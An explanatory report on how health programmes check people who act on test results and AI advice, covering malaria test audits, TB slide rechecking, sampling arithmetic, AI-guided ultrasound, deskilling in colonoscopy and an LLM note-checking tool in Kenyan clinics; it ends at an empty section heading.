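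Recognising a failed test in a quiz is easier than acting on one in a busy clinic. Lindblade, Mpimbaza and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of the recording and reporting*, had research assistants photograph 102,337 tests at public clinics in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda. A panel then read the photographs without seeing the clinics' records. The panel judged 227 tests invalid, and clinic staff had entered every one of them in the register as positive or negative. (Some may have been slow rather than failed. Of 62 invalid cassettes that the researchers stored, 50 showed a readable result a month later.)

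The other errors in the registers are harder to explain by poor eyesight or training. Depending on the country, staff recorded as positive between 5.1% and 7.3% of all results that the panel did not read as positive, and recorded as negative between 0.7% and 3.7% that it did not read as negative. People who overlook faint lines should mostly record positive tests as negative. Lindblade and colleagues suspect that some staff wrote "positive" wrongly on purpose. Health ministries and donors compare the number of positive tests with the number of malaria treatments handed out, so a worker who treats a patient after a negative test has a reason to record the test as positive. In Côte d'Ivoire, staff who said they might treat such a patient had twice the odds of making this error, and staff who were better at performing the test had more than three times the odds of the least proficient. Neither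 pattern held in Nigeria or Uganda.

The audit also seems to have changed behaviour. Once it began in Côte d'Ivoire, the share of tests reported as positive fell from 85.3% to 68.2% in the clinics under observation but rose from 86.1% to 89.3% in comparison clinics. The changes in the other three countries were smaller and could have been due to chance. Staff may respond to an audit that compares two sets of records simply by making the records agree, but a photograph of the cassette is much harder to alter.

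### Treating malaria after a negative test

A rapid malaria test is a simple form of advice from a device, which a health worker can follow or override. *Health workers' compliance to rapid diagnostic tests (RDTs) to guide malaria treatment* (Kabaghe, Visser and colleagues, 2016) pooled 14 studies from sub-Saharan Africa. Health workers gave malaria drugs to 97% of patients with a positive test and withheld them from 78% of those with a negative one. Community health workers withheld them from 95% of patients with a negative test and clinicians from 75%, so clinicians overrode negative results about five times as often.

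Training may not be the whole reason. All three estimates for community health workers come from studies in Ghana and Uganda with the same first author. Among clinicians, compliance with negative results ranged from 31% in a Zambian study to 96% in a Tanzanian one, so the setting matters a great deal. The review also reverses the result of one Malawian study. It lists 57.9% of the patients with negative tests as untreated, but the original paper, *Comparative field performance and adherence to test results*, reports that 223 of 385 (57.9%) were treated. The staff in that study were clinicians and nurses, so correcting the entry would make the more highly trained groups look even less compliant.

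The share of patients treated despite a negative test also varies between community programmes. In *Success or failure of critical steps in community case management of malaria*, a systematic review, it ranged from 0.2% to 58%, although it was below 10% in most studies. In one study, community workers with a range of health duties gave malaria drugs to 24.8% of patients with negative tests, compared with 10.4% for medicine distributors trained only in test-based malaria care. Such comparisons need care, because "following the guidelines" can cover several things. *Monitoring, characterization and control of chronic, symptomatic malaria infections in rural Zambia* rates community health workers as acting correctly in 78% of contacts and health facilities in only 53%, but most of the facilities' errors were failures to test patients at all.

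Kabaghe and colleagues think trained staff trust symptoms and past experience more than the test. Staff also face patients who expect malaria drugs, and often have no other diagnosis to offer. In one Tanzanian study, 14 of 20 health workers believed the tests gave false negatives. The tests can indeed miss infections with few parasites, or with strains that lack the protein the test detects. Overriding a test is under-reliance only if the test was right, and the pooled figures do not separate overrides of correct results from overrides of wrong ones.

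In the Malawian study, staff at clinics with a microscope had been told to follow the microscopy result when it disagreed with the rapid test. They treated 99% of patients with a negative rapid test but positive microscopy, and only 7% of patients who were negative on both. In clinics without a microscope, staff treated 58% of patients with a negative rapid test. A second test apparently settled doubts that training had not. But staff with a microscope also treated 54% of patients with a positive rapid test and negative microscopy, against their instructions, so part of what looks like judgement was a readiness to treat whenever either test was positive.

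The community health workers' record is only partly reassuring for someone overseeing an AI system. They follow an accurate device more faithfully than clinicians do, and their patients benefit, but they would probably follow a faulty batch of tests just as faithfully. A programme that relies on them needs another way to find out when the device is faulty or someone has misread it.

### Rereading tuberculosis slides

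Tuberculosis laboratories use external quality assessment, in which outsiders check a sample of a laboratory's work. To diagnose tuberculosis by microscope, a technician smears the patient's sputum on a glass slide, stains it and counts the bacteria that hold the dye. The result is negative, scanty (one to nine bacteria in 100 fields of view), or a grade from 1+ to 3+. The slide can be kept, so another person can check the reading later.

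Many programmes used to reread every positive slide and 10% of the negative ones. In international guidelines in 2002, the US public health agency CDC and several partner organisations advised against this because it overloads busy laboratories and examines too few slides from small ones. They recommended rereading a random sample, with a reader who doesn't know the original results. The Stop TB Partnership's *Rechecking acid-fast bacilli smears for external quality assessment* describes the procedure in detail.

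The laboratory keeps all its slides. Every three months a supervisor visits and selects some from the register, so the technician can't choose the best ones. The supervisor picks a starting point with a random number, such as the last digit on a banknote, and then takes slides at a fixed interval. An experienced microscopist, the *first controller*, reads the numbered slides without seeing the laboratory's results. A coordinator compares the two sets of readings and sends the slides on which they differ to a *second controller*, who settles the disagreement. The second controller sees both readings, but the form varies their order to hide which one is the laboratory's. The second controller starts by assuming that bacteria are present and searches for longer. If one reader saw a few bacteria and the other saw none, the second controller must examine five lengths of the smear before calling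 it negative.

The umpire's reading determines whether the laboratory or the first controller made the mistake. Slides with serious errors go back to the laboratory, where the technician can try to point out bacteria that the controllers did not find. If the laboratories under one controller together detect more true positives than the controller does, the programme discards that controller's results and either replaces the controller or reduces their workload.

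The response depends on the pattern of errors. One clear positive that turns out to be negative may be a clerical slip, and usually leads to no action. If most of a laboratory's clear positives are false, an expert visits at once. After a full year's sample, the programme also flags laboratories that find less than three-quarters of the positives the controllers find, or whose positive results are right less than 90% of the time (if more than one clear false positive is involved). Because a careless reader and a broken microscope produce similar numbers but need different remedies, the expert looks at the error slides through the laboratory's own microscope, asks the technician to point out what they took for bacteria, and inspects the stain.

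The procedure cannot catch bacteria that both the laboratory and the first controller missed, because it counts both as correct whenever they agree. It also takes a lot of time. A controller should reread no more than five to ten slides a day, and each controller serves 10 to 20 laboratories. Stop TB Partnership advises choosing controllers who have the time, and warns that busy heads of laboratories are rarely the best choice.

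Programmes without enough controllers can use *panel testing*, in which a reference laboratory sends out slides with known answers. CDC considers this less effective than rechecking because it does not monitor routine work. A technician who knows that a slide is a test can take longer over it. The panel can also be wrong, so several technicians at the reference laboratory first read a sample from each batch. Panels are still useful for checking people after training or for finding very poor performance quickly.

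WHO's training module *External Quality Assessment* summarises a pilot in Mexico in which controllers found a significantly higher percentage of errors on randomly selected, blinded slides than on slides that were neither. A controller who knows the first result presumably tends to agree with it.

### Whether the errors fell

Nsawotebba, Ibanda and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program*, analysed ten years of rechecking in Uganda. Among the 660 laboratories that took part throughout, the share of negative results that were false fell from 2.9% in 2008 to 0.7% in 2017. The share of positive results that were false fell proportionally less, from 12.8% to 8.6%. Clear false positives, where the technician reported at least 1+ on a negative slide, went from 10.0% to 7.6%, with no statistically significant trend. Such errors can put people without tuberculosis on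 treatment, and the Stop TB Partnership regards them as signs of a serious problem when they are frequent.

There was no comparison group, so other laboratory improvements over the decade may account for some of the change. Still, the fall in missed cases is large and fairly steady, and it happened as the whole network grew from 660 to 1,405 laboratories.

Technicians can also have a low error rate and still miss cases, because a slide made from a poor specimen may not show the patient's tuberculosis even when it is read correctly. *Tuberculosis Laboratory Diagnosis Quality Assurance among Public Health Facilities* reports that controllers in West Amhara, Ethiopia, reread 39,725 slides and found 161 errors, or 0.4%, but that specimen quality was poor in 134 of the 201 laboratories. *Blinded rechecking of sputum smear microscopy performance in public health facilities* reports that in Tigray,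 also in Ethiopia, the share of good specimens rose from 53% to 69% between 2017 and the end of 2018, as rechecking continued.

### How much a small sample can tell

*Lot quality assurance sampling* comes from factories of the 1920s. *Are Patent Medicine Vendors Effective Agents in Malaria Control* explains it with the example of an inspector who tests a few light bulbs from a batch and rejects the whole batch if more than a set number are faulty. The inspector learns whether the batch is probably acceptable, but not the exact share of faulty bulbs.

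Health programmes use the same idea for people. Suppose a supervisor checks n randomly chosen cases and passes the worker if at least c are correct. If the worker is right with probability p each time, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n,k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−k), summed over k from c to n

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. Programmes often set n at 19, according to *Independent evaluation of a canine Echinococcosis Control Programme in Hobukesar County*, which applies the method to tapeworm control in China. It takes as the pass mark the smallest number of successes at which the cumulative probability exceeds 10% for someone exactly on target. With a target of 80%, the chance of getting 12 or fewer right is 6.8% and the chance of getting 13 or fewer right is 16.3%, so the pass mark is 13.

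| Worker's true share of correct cases | Chance of at least 13 correct out of 19 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 65% | 48% |
| 80% | 93% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

So 19 cases are enough to tell a good worker from one who is guessing. But a worker who is right 65% of the time will pass about half the time, and 19 cases can't distinguish 90% accuracy from 95%. Finer distinctions require larger samples. *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi* describes a scheme that used 76 records per clinic to separate clinics whose records were at least 95% accurate from those at 85% or less. Seven discrepancies meant that a clinic failed and its records were fully reviewed.

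The rarer positive tuberculosis slides are, the more slides controllers need to recheck to assess a laboratory. The Stop TB Partnership's table gives the number needed each year to test whether a laboratory finds at least 80% of the positives that the controllers find: 28 if 35% of the laboratory's slides are positive, 96 if 10% are, and 318 if 2.5% are. If the controllers cannot recheck that many, the programme may lower the 80% target, to 65% if necessary. Uganda took 40 slides a year from each laboratory.

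The formula assumes that each case is an independent draw. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* notes that the standard design relies on simple random sampling. If a supervisor checks 19 cases from a morning when the worker was using a bad batch of tests, the sample contains much less information than 19 independently drawn cases.

For rare errors the arithmetic is discouraging. If an error occurs in a share e of cases, the chance of seeing at least one in n cases is 1 − (1−e)^n. For that chance to reach 95%,

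n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−e)

If e is 2%, the required sample is 149 cases. A sample of 19 would contain no errors 68% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence of safety. For an error that occurs once in 200 cases, the required sample is 598. These figures assume that the reviewer never misses an error. If the reviewer notices only 60% of errors, the detectable rate falls from 2% to 1.2%, and the required sample grows from 149 to 249.

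### Using the same methods on AI advice

AI advice is easier to sample than slides in one respect, because software can record every case. Each record would need to include the health worker's plan before the advice, the advice itself and the final plan. Reviewers should then sample at random from all cases, including those where the AI raised no objection. Reviewing only complaints and flagged cases would miss the errors that nobody noticed.

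Blinding takes more effort. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first is as open to automation bias as the health worker was, so reviewers should write down their own answer from the facts of the case before seeing the AI's. When the two disagree, an umpire can judge both answers without knowing which came from the AI. Hiding the source is simple for a slide grade but harder for free text, because the style may reveal who wrote it.

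A random sample is also a poor way to measure how well the overseer catches errors, because most of the cases in it contain none. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a supervisor would have to review about 950 cases to see how a worker handled 19 pieces of wrong advice. Test cases with planted errors solve this problem, as tuberculosis panels do, but both measure what people can do when they know they are being tested. Hiding planted errors in real consultations would show what people usually do, but the software would have to withdraw the bad advice before it harmed a patient. The planted errors would also have to resemble the AI's own, and few people writing test cases would have thought of the misread "FGC" in the Kenyan records.

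Stop rules need someone with the authority to switch the system off, and a way to treat patients while it is off. They should also cover updates. A technician's skill changes slowly, but a developer can replace an AI model overnight, and the sample checked before the change may not reflect how the new model performs.

All of these checks depend on knowing the right answer. Lindblade and colleagues required each of their 20 panel members to pass a test on 50 photographs first. For the first two to four weeks in each country, three members read every photograph, and they agreed almost perfectly (a score above 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement). The researchers waited until then to let one person read each photograph, with further checks. The panel could agree so well because its question was narrow. Members only had to say which lines were visible. Treatment plans raise broader questions,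 and the doctors in the Kano study disagreed on them. A programme that uses a panel of physicians as its reference standard should measure how much they disagree before it counts anyone else's errors.

The evidence also has to last, and even malaria cassettes change. After a month in storage, 4.9% of positive tests had turned negative and 4.8% of negative tests had turned positive, which is about as common as the recording errors an auditor would be looking for. A patient's case record may never have included the deciding fact. Finding such omissions would require a second clinician to see some of the patients again, preferably the same day, which is expensive.

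### Software that rejects poor images

Sampling finds mistakes after they happen, while a *quality gate* is meant to prevent some of them by rejecting input that is too poor to use. *Use of a health worker-targeted smartphone app* (Skjefte, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple example, a phone app tried with health workers in Kenya. The app checked each photograph of a malaria test and prompted the worker to take another if the cassette was missing or badly framed. Of the photographs workers uploaded, 91.4% passed at the first attempt. The app also prompted workers for a reason when they recorded giving malaria drugs after a negative test, which still happened in 3.5% of all encounters.

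Heart ultrasound is a harder case, because a beginner may not know what a usable picture looks like. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) tested HeartFocus, which shows the user how to move the probe and records a clip automatically once the image is good enough. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience had half a day's training and practised on up to nine patients. They then scanned 240 patients in two teaching hospitals, in France and the United States. Five cardiologists, who were not told who had made each scan, judged all 240 of the nurses' scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the size of the right ventricle, and fluid around the heart. They judged 78.3% of the nurses' scans good enough to assess the size of the large vein that enters the heart from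 below, compared with 98.3% of the experts' scans.

The nurses could bypass the gate, and the results show what it was worth.

| How the nurse recorded the clip | Share of clips | Share of good enough quality |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, when the software approved the image | 67.4% | 99.7% |
| Best clip so far, chosen by the software | 21.3% | 93.9% |
| Manually | 11.3% | 40.5% |

The nurses recorded about 160 of the roughly 195 poor clips manually. They probably did so for the most difficult views, so manual recording did not necessarily cause the poor quality. Blocking it would have kept out those 160 poor clips, but also about 110 usable ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the patient can have another scan. The maker of HeartFocus funded the trial and employed several of the researchers, and no group of novices scanned without the software.

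Results outside large hospitals have been weaker. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten non-experts in rural and remote Australia, including six nurses and two Aboriginal health workers, who scanned 181 patients with guidance software from Caption Health. Views from beside the breastbone were good enough in 72% of patients, views from the tip of the heart in 55%, and both in only 45% (81 patients). *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an earlier trial of the same company's software with nurses in two US hospitals, where experts judged 98.8% of scans adequate for assessing the left ventricle and fluid around the heart. The measures differ, since the hospital reviewers judged whether a whole scan could answer a few questions, while Wright and colleagues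 scored the views. Even so, the gap is wide enough to doubt that hospital results will hold in a remote clinic.

Scans improved after a user's first ten, and doctors did better than the others. But neither difference remained once the analysis accounted for repeated scans by the same person, and with ten users it is hard to separate practice from talent. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality*, a small comparison on healthy volunteers, found that a different guidance system helped doctors with two or three years of training but not novices with 20 minutes of training. A built-in check can flag an unusable image without giving a beginner the skill to get a better one. Wright and colleagues consider their own success rate suited to occasional use when no sonographer is available, rather than to routine task-shifting.

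## Resuscitation training and colonoscopy: how checking skills fade

A health worker trained to question AI advice may no longer be able to do it a year later. She may lose the skill through lack of practice (*skill decay*) or because a machine now does part of the work (*deskilling*). A worker who has had the machine since her first day may never acquire the skill. These problems look the same in daily work, because in each case someone misses an error, so researchers need different studies to tell them apart. They can detect skill decay by testing the same people twice with little practice in between. To detect deskilling, they have to compare people's unaided work before and after the machine arrived. To detect a failure to learn, they have to compare beginners who learn with the machine to beginners who learn without it.

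Deskilling is mainly a risk for overseers who once met the intended standard. The health worker in Kano never had a physician's ability to judge a treatment plan, so she can't lose it. She could lose some of what her diploma taught her, such as choosing a treatment for a common complaint without help. The larger risk is that she never gets better at judging the AI's objections, because she can do her job by accepting or ignoring them all. If a short course taught her to spot bad advice, that skill will fade unless she uses it.

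### Seven months after a resuscitation course

The Helping Babies Breathe course teaches birth attendants in places with few resources to dry and stimulate a newborn who isn't breathing and, if that fails, to start pushing air into the lungs with a bag and mask within a minute of birth. *Helping Babies Breathe (HBB) training* (Bang, Patel and colleagues, 2016) followed the course in 71 health facilities in India and Kenya. The training lasted three days and had no lectures. Each trainer taught no more than six trainees, who practised on a mannequin.

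| Test | Before the course | Right after | About 7 months later | After a half-day refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written test (14 of 17 questions right) | 74% passed | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Bag and mask on a mannequin (all 7 steps) | 5% | 97% | not tested | 97% |
| Full emergency scenario (14 of 18 steps) | not tested | 99% | 81% | 99% |

The written test would have given a false picture both times. Before the course, three-quarters of the staff passed it and almost none could ventilate a mannequin. Seven months later nearly everyone still passed it, but about one in five failed the scenario. (*Educational outcomes of Helping Babies Breathe training at a community hospital*, from Honduras, also found that trainees picked up the knowledge easily and struggled with the bag and mask.)

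These figures probably understate the decay. The programme trained 2,227 people, but the table covers only the 835 doctors and nurses who still attended births regularly and came to the refresher. They also had far more support than most health workers get. They were told to practise with the bag and mask every day, they had a debriefing after every resuscitation, and a trainer came to observe them each month.

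It is unclear whether the daily practice failed or staff skipped it, because nobody recorded how much anyone practised. Supervisors reported that doctors practised less than nurses, often because they were too busy, and doctors failed the later scenario more often (25% against 16%). But that gap disappeared after adjusting for the type of facility and other differences. The odds of losing the skill were almost nine times as high for staff in the largest hospitals as for staff in primary facilities, though the confidence interval ran from about 3 to 27.

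Attending many births did not prevent skill loss either. Among staff who attended more than 40 a month, 28% lost the skill, compared with 16% to 19% of those who attended fewer, though there was no clear difference in the adjusted analysis. Most newborns start breathing without a mask, so a busy attendant often practises the routine part of the job but seldom the emergency part. Someone who checks a mostly reliable AI system is in a similar position.

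The study can't show whether a few minutes of practice a day works better than an occasional refresher. Bang and colleagues cite a 2015 expert consensus that found no evidence-based strategy for maintaining resuscitation skills but still recommended a refresher at least once a year. Smaller studies give some hints. Researchers in northern Uganda randomly assigned 26 facilities with 86 birth attendants to the standard course or to one that used video to debrief trainees. *Adding video-debriefing to Helping-Babies-Breathe training enhanced retention of neonatal resuscitation knowledge* reports better retention with the video after six months. Ethiopian midwives in *Impact of an Educational Clinical Video Combined with Standard Helping Babies Breathe* did not show the expected decline over seven months, with or without access to an extra teaching video. Researchers tested both groups several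 times in those months, and the tests may have worked as short practice sessions.

Bang's trainees were doctors and nurses, but unsupervised community health workers in Counihan and colleagues' Zambian study also lost the harder skill first, which was reading faint lines on malaria tests.

A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles, found no measurable loss of skill right after training. After more than a year without use, performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, which would put the average person below about 92% of newly trained people. Cognitive tasks faded more than physical ones, and tasks that demanded accuracy faded more than those that demanded speed. The resuscitation results, where knowledge held up and hands-on skill did not, can fit this pattern. A multiple-choice question shows the right answer among the options, whereas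 the scenario required staff to recall steps in order and decide what to do next. Judging an AI system's objection to a treatment plan is closer to the scenario, since nobody supplies a list of possible flaws.

These averages are a poor guide to how often people need retraining. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from workplace training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 457 reports about skills with a physical component, criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps.

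### Polish doctors on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark anything in the live video that looks like a polyp. The doctor then has to dismiss false alarms and find growths the software missed, which takes the same skill as searching without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 for a trial that used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one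 adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when the software was on. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a less worrying explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does one part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is absent or misleading.

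But the detection rate may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were somewhat younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) thinks that differences between the patient groups probably remain despite the adjustment. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor takes to draw the camera back out and can strongly affect detection. The doctors may have hurried because they had more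 patients to examine.

Chance could also have exaggerated the fall. Detection rates fell most, by 12.1 and 8.4 points, at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The colonoscopies *with* AI in the second period are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, lower than their own rate without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues infer that randomised trials may have overstated the software's benefit, because the doctors in them had got worse at working without it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

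Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time is unlikely to explain their result, since the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. That is reasonable, but it also makes it hard to believe that the doctors lost a skill in those same months. If the effect is real, it looks more like a change in attention, and a refresher course might do little to correct that.

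### Norway and Japan find no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a trial at three Norwegian clinics in which 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

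| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The Norwegian doctors no longer had the software in the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

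The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen five points, from 28.3% to about 23%. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning on the job could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

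*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese hospital that had installed AI detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, the adenoma detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software was installed continued to improve, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. The study was not randomised, and matching the patients left some odd differences, such as invasive cancer being found in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues attribute this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, because the cancers were large enough to see without AI. They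 also consider the studies of deskilling too different from one another to support a definite conclusion.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. That result has serious rival explanations, and the two more reassuring studies could have missed a moderate effect. None of the three measured how often doctors caught the software's mistakes. Relying on a machine for much longer may do more damage. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

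### Learning with the answer at hand

The evidence that AI help can stop people from learning is better, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without it. In a trial that Lenharo describes, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the part of the quiz most like overseeing an AI system.

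*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives more detail on Shen and Tamkin's trial. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, which puts the average AI user below about three-quarters of the other group. The AI users did not finish significantly faster either. Those who delegated the work to the assistant scored lowest, but participants chose how to use it, so those who delegated may have been weaker or less interested to begin with. The trial covers one task and one quiz, and can't show whether the engineers would have caught up after a month on the job.

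School mathematics shows a similar gap between performance and learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Anyone judging these students by their practice results would have thought the tutor was teaching them well.

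The harm probably depends on whether the learner or the AI does the work. The same review describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. In a trial of 54 people learning to code, *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned each person to an ordinary AI assistant, an AI teacher that would not give complete solutions, or the same kind of teacher with a workbench for running and debugging code. The group with the workbench learned most. Every group had AI, so the study doesn't show whether any of them learned more than they would have without it.

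Studies of trainee doctors are less clear. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software later did better colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones, but the study compared only six people, using existing records. In Pedersen's trial, the inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. After it was removed, almost none of that gain remained once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination (odds ratio 1.03). The doctors had not become worse, but they had apparently learned little from months of seeing the software mark polyps.

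The order of work is encouraging for the health worker in Kano because she writes her own plan before the LLM comments. She therefore practises the whole task with every patient, much as the people in the communication trial did. There are also some signs that clinicians in Kenya learned from an AI system's alerts about their notes. If a clinic had the LLM draft the plan for her to approve, to save time, she would be in a position much closer to that of the engineers who delegated.

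### Why a better AI system gives less practice

Even an overseer who does her own work before getting the AI's advice needs to see wrong advice to learn to reject it. As the AI system improves, she sees less of it. In N cases with an AI error rate of e, she sees N·e pieces of wrong advice and rejects N·e(1−a_w) of them, where a_w is the chance that she accepts wrong advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sees 400 cases a month and rejects 40% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice.

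| AI error rate | Wrong advice per month | Wrong advice she rejects | Right advice she rejects | Share of her rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 32 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 41% |
| 2% | 8 | 3.2 | 19.6 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 0.8 | 19.9 | 4% |

With an error rate of 8%, she has about 13 justified rejections a month to learn from. With 0.5%, she has less than one, and 20 mistaken ones. If someone tells her each time who was right, she will learn to stop objecting, which is the correct lesson for most patients, but without that feedback she won't learn much.

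Staff who resuscitate newborns can stay in practice more easily than people who oversee an LLM. In *Evaluation of Helping Babies Breathe Quality Improvement Cycle (HBB-QIC)*, a study from Nepal, the 137 nursing staff performed an average of three resuscitations a month. The overseer in the example rejects about as many wrong recommendations a month when the error rate is 2%. But a birth attendant can see that a baby isn't breathing, and she soon finds out whether her efforts worked. Wrong advice from an LLM reads just like right advice, and the overseer may not learn the outcome because the patient may never return.

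In the example, patients are much safer even if her own skill fades a little, because the improvement from 8% to 0.5% cuts the wrong advice that gets past her from about 19 cases a month to about one. Some lost skills also stop being useful. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that young doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he thinks surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

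The analogy works only while the AI stays accurate. If it got worse after the overseer had got used to a system that is almost always right, the clinic would be relying on her most when she was least ready to catch errors. Suppose a faulty update returns the error rate to 8% and she now rejects only 10% of wrong advice. About 29 wrong recommendations a month would get past her, compared with 19 before. These figures are calculated, not observed.

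### Practice cases, days without AI and planted errors

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo in June 2026 that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The proposed remedies have uneven support.

Practice cases have the best evidence, though it comes from resuscitation and not from AI. In Bang's study, half a day with a mannequin and video clips brought the pass rate back up from 81% to 99%. A similar session for overseers would need cases that include wrong advice, immediate feedback on each answer, and experts who agree on the right answer. Such agreement is easier to reach on ventilating a mannequin than on treating high blood pressure in Kano. The session would also have to test people on whole cases, since a written quiz on the AI system's known weaknesses could miss a decline in skill, as the resuscitation quiz did.

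van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and measuring people's performance with and without it separately. They offer no trial of this. The colonoscopy studies contain something like one by accident, because the Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction. If they did lose skill, then frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without the software, and their detection rate held up. Neither group got special feedback on its unaided work, which might have made a difference.

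For an overseer below the intended standard, unaided sessions also preserve a level of skill that may never have been enough. If the AI improves her decisions, her patients get worse care during those sessions. Having her write a plan before she sees the AI's advice gives her unaided practice without withholding that help from her patients.

Planting errors would give her more wrong advice to reject, and she could be told at once whether she had caught it. A programme can also use planted errors for quality control. None of the colonoscopy or learning studies described here tried them, and they could make her too suspicious. At an error rate of 0.5%, she sees two real errors and 398 correct recommendations a month. If planted errors led her to reject 6% of the correct recommendations instead of 5%, she would reject about four more of them each month, twice the number of real errors. Whether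 planting errors would still be worthwhile depends on how harmful the real errors are and how good her own plans are when she rejects the advice. A programme that plants errors should therefore also measure how often its staff reject good advice.

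## Kenya: clinical officers with an AI that checks their notes

Penda Health, a private social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has unusually good records of how its staff respond to an AI system's advice, including how often they reject correct advice. Its clinical officers have had an LLM tool called AI Consult since February 2024. The tool comments on their notes during the visit, and the officer makes the final decision about how to respond, whereas in Kano a physician then examined every patient.

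In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow box on her screen then displayed advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The advice specified a check she could do on the spot, so she did not need a cardiologist's knowledge to judge it. She finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong.

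### From a button to an automatic check

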